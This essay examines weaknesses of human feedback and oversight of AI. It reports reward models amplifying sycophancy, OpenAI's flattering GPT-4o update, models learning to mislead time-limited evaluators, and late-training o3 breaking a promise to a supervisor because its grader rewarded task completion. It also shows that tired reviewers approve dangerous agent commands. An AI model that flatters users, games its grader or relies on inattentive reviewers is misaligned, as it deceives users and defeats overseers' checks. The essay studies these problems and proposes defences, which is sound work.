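Human ratings have less of a consistent pattern to predict when replies are hardest to judge. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when raters disagreed or the replies were of similar quality. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated replies about mental health. Their agreement on how well replies kept appropriate boundaries was only 0.087, on a scale from 0 (ratings don't depend on the reply at all) to 1 (ratings depend entirely on the reply). A reward model trained on such ratings would mostly learn the quirks of particular raters.

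Even a perfect prediction of whether people will approve of an answer does not show whether the answer is true. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, sorts earlier tests by whether they measure correctness or agreement with a person or another model. A reward model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### How a slight bias grows in training

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias in ratings can produce a lot of it.

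Like Cicero's planning method, training usually rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Ideally, each reply's final probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters have a slight preference for agreement and choose an agreeing reply over a correction 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.405 in the scores. If all agreeing replies score the same, and so do all corrections, training has these effects:

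| β | Share of replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

A 60/40 preference among raters becomes near certainty in the model, because each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

Shapira and colleagues checked how often public reward models have such a bias. For each of many factual questions, they added a false belief from the user, then had a model write 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

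The corrections scored higher on the remaining questions. When the researchers generated several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, considering more replies increased sycophancy on the questions with a biased reward and reduced it on the others. Training strengthens whichever kind of reply raters prefer, and they prefer the truthful one more often.

Raters might favour replies that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who asked the question also rates the replies.

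### An update that users liked

ChatGPT users rate replies to their own questions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update's training had used these ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

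The update had passed the company's checks. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of thumbs ratings, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody has published an experiment that separates their effects. But the last check before release could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether users liked the model, and the model had become sycophantic by pleasing users too much.

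### When the judge can't see the facts

More worryingly, training a model on human approval may make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge work that a model produced before and after such training. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a long text and ten minutes for each computer program.

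| Task | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became more convincing but hardly more accurate. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the texts so short that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models were given none of the text, so they couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

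When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on human approval can create a reason to mislead, but doubt that the original figures show how much this happens in normal training.

I think that is right. The experiment is better evidence about an unusual case, where the judge lacks the facts and a reply can earn a higher score only by sounding correct. That case may become more common as people ask AI systems to do work they can't check themselves.

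### Fitted to errors, or tracking the grader?

All of these results could occur in a system that doesn't represent its overseer. If raters reward agreement, training makes agreement more likely, even if the model contains no information about the raters. Such a model has only been fitted to its overseers' errors, whereas another model could represent whoever grades it, predict what the grader will reward and act accordingly. The two models may behave identically during training and differently once the grading changes.

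Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model is seeking reward or has only learned a fixed habit. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task no matter what, and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. If the model had learned only a fixed habit, the two copies should behave alike.

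In one coding test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching the grader's preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. The late version often wrote out the reason for its choice.

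The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, company leaders or a fictional EU law. Its choices between the other three changed less, so it had not simply become more responsive to every authority. They also tested the method on models trained to please a grader, users or company leaders. It mostly identified which of these a model had been trained to please, though less reliably for users.

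This is good evidence that o3 came to track its grader during that run. But the evidence comes from one run of one family of models, on mostly short coding tasks graded by software. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of its internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. None of this shows a model predicting the judgement of a particular human reviewer. Fitting to raters' errors is enough to explain the sycophancy that users and researchers have documented.

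The remedy depends on which kind of model it is. The behaviour of a model fitted to its raters' errors doesn't depend on the risk of detection, so random checks won't deter it, though they will give an unbiased estimate of its error rate. Correcting the ratings and retraining it should help. A model that tracks its grader is closer to the inspected party in the inspection game, and its good behaviour may last only as long as it predicts that someone will reward it.

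### Approving by habit

Many AI agents ask their users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Human-factors researchers have long studied a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people watched simulated flight instruments with or without a computer's help. Those with help missed far more of the events that the computer failed to flag than those without it.

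Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything.

An experiment gives clearer evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

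The inspection game shows how little such checking is worth. If a check detects a violation with probability λ, the value of violating becomes 1 − 5λc. With the same made-up payoffs as before, and a reviewer who looks at every single item (c = 1), the results are:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Value of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 0.15 |
| Testers, average | 13.6% | 0.32 |
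| Testers, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 0.75 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | −3.45 |

A tired reviewer who looks at every item deters no better than a perfect reviewer who looks at 5% of them. Reviewing more items can't fix this, because the tired reviewer already looks at them all.

Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product, which now uses the automated check by default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting real projects might be more careful. Still, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual.

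### Making checks harder to predict

The simplest remedy for predictable selection is to have a computer draw a random number for each item, with no quota, and reveal the result only after the work is finished. The odds of selection can be higher for items where a mistake would do more damage. This takes almost no effort, but it helps only if the selected items are then checked well.

Reviewers are likely to catch more if they get fewer requests. An automated check can handle routine commands and leave people to judge plans, which they do seem to read. The check will also make mistakes, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

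Adding reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. Three reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 94% if their mistakes are independent, but still only 60% if they all miss the same errors. In Anthropic's figures, the testers did worse on the dangerous commands that the automated check missed. They caught just six of those 116 commands, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the check had blocked. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Reviewers who all read the same explanation from an AI system may also share blind spots, because a well-chosen explanation can sway people without their noticing.

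An organisation can find out how much reviewers miss by planting items whose correct answers it already knows, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. With a hundred planted items, an organisation could measure a 14% detection rate to within about seven percentage points. The planted items have to look like ordinary work and turn up at random, or reviewers will learn to be careful only with them.

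The same idea works for reward models. Shapira and colleagues' questions with false beliefs have known answers, so they show where a reward model favours agreement before anyone trains on it. The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.405 would return the model to its original 30%. They haven't tested their version of the penalty, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply only hints at it. They also suggest, but haven't tested, having someone other than the person who asked rate the replies.

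OpenAI responded to its failed update partly by relying on more than one kind of judgement. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' ratings look good. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers, whose unease had been its best warning.

When a model tracks its grader, what the grader rewards may matter more than how often it checks. The late version of o3 broke its promise in only 9% of cases when its training documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. This is a large improvement, but Højmark and colleagues warn that such honesty may not last where the model expects no grader.
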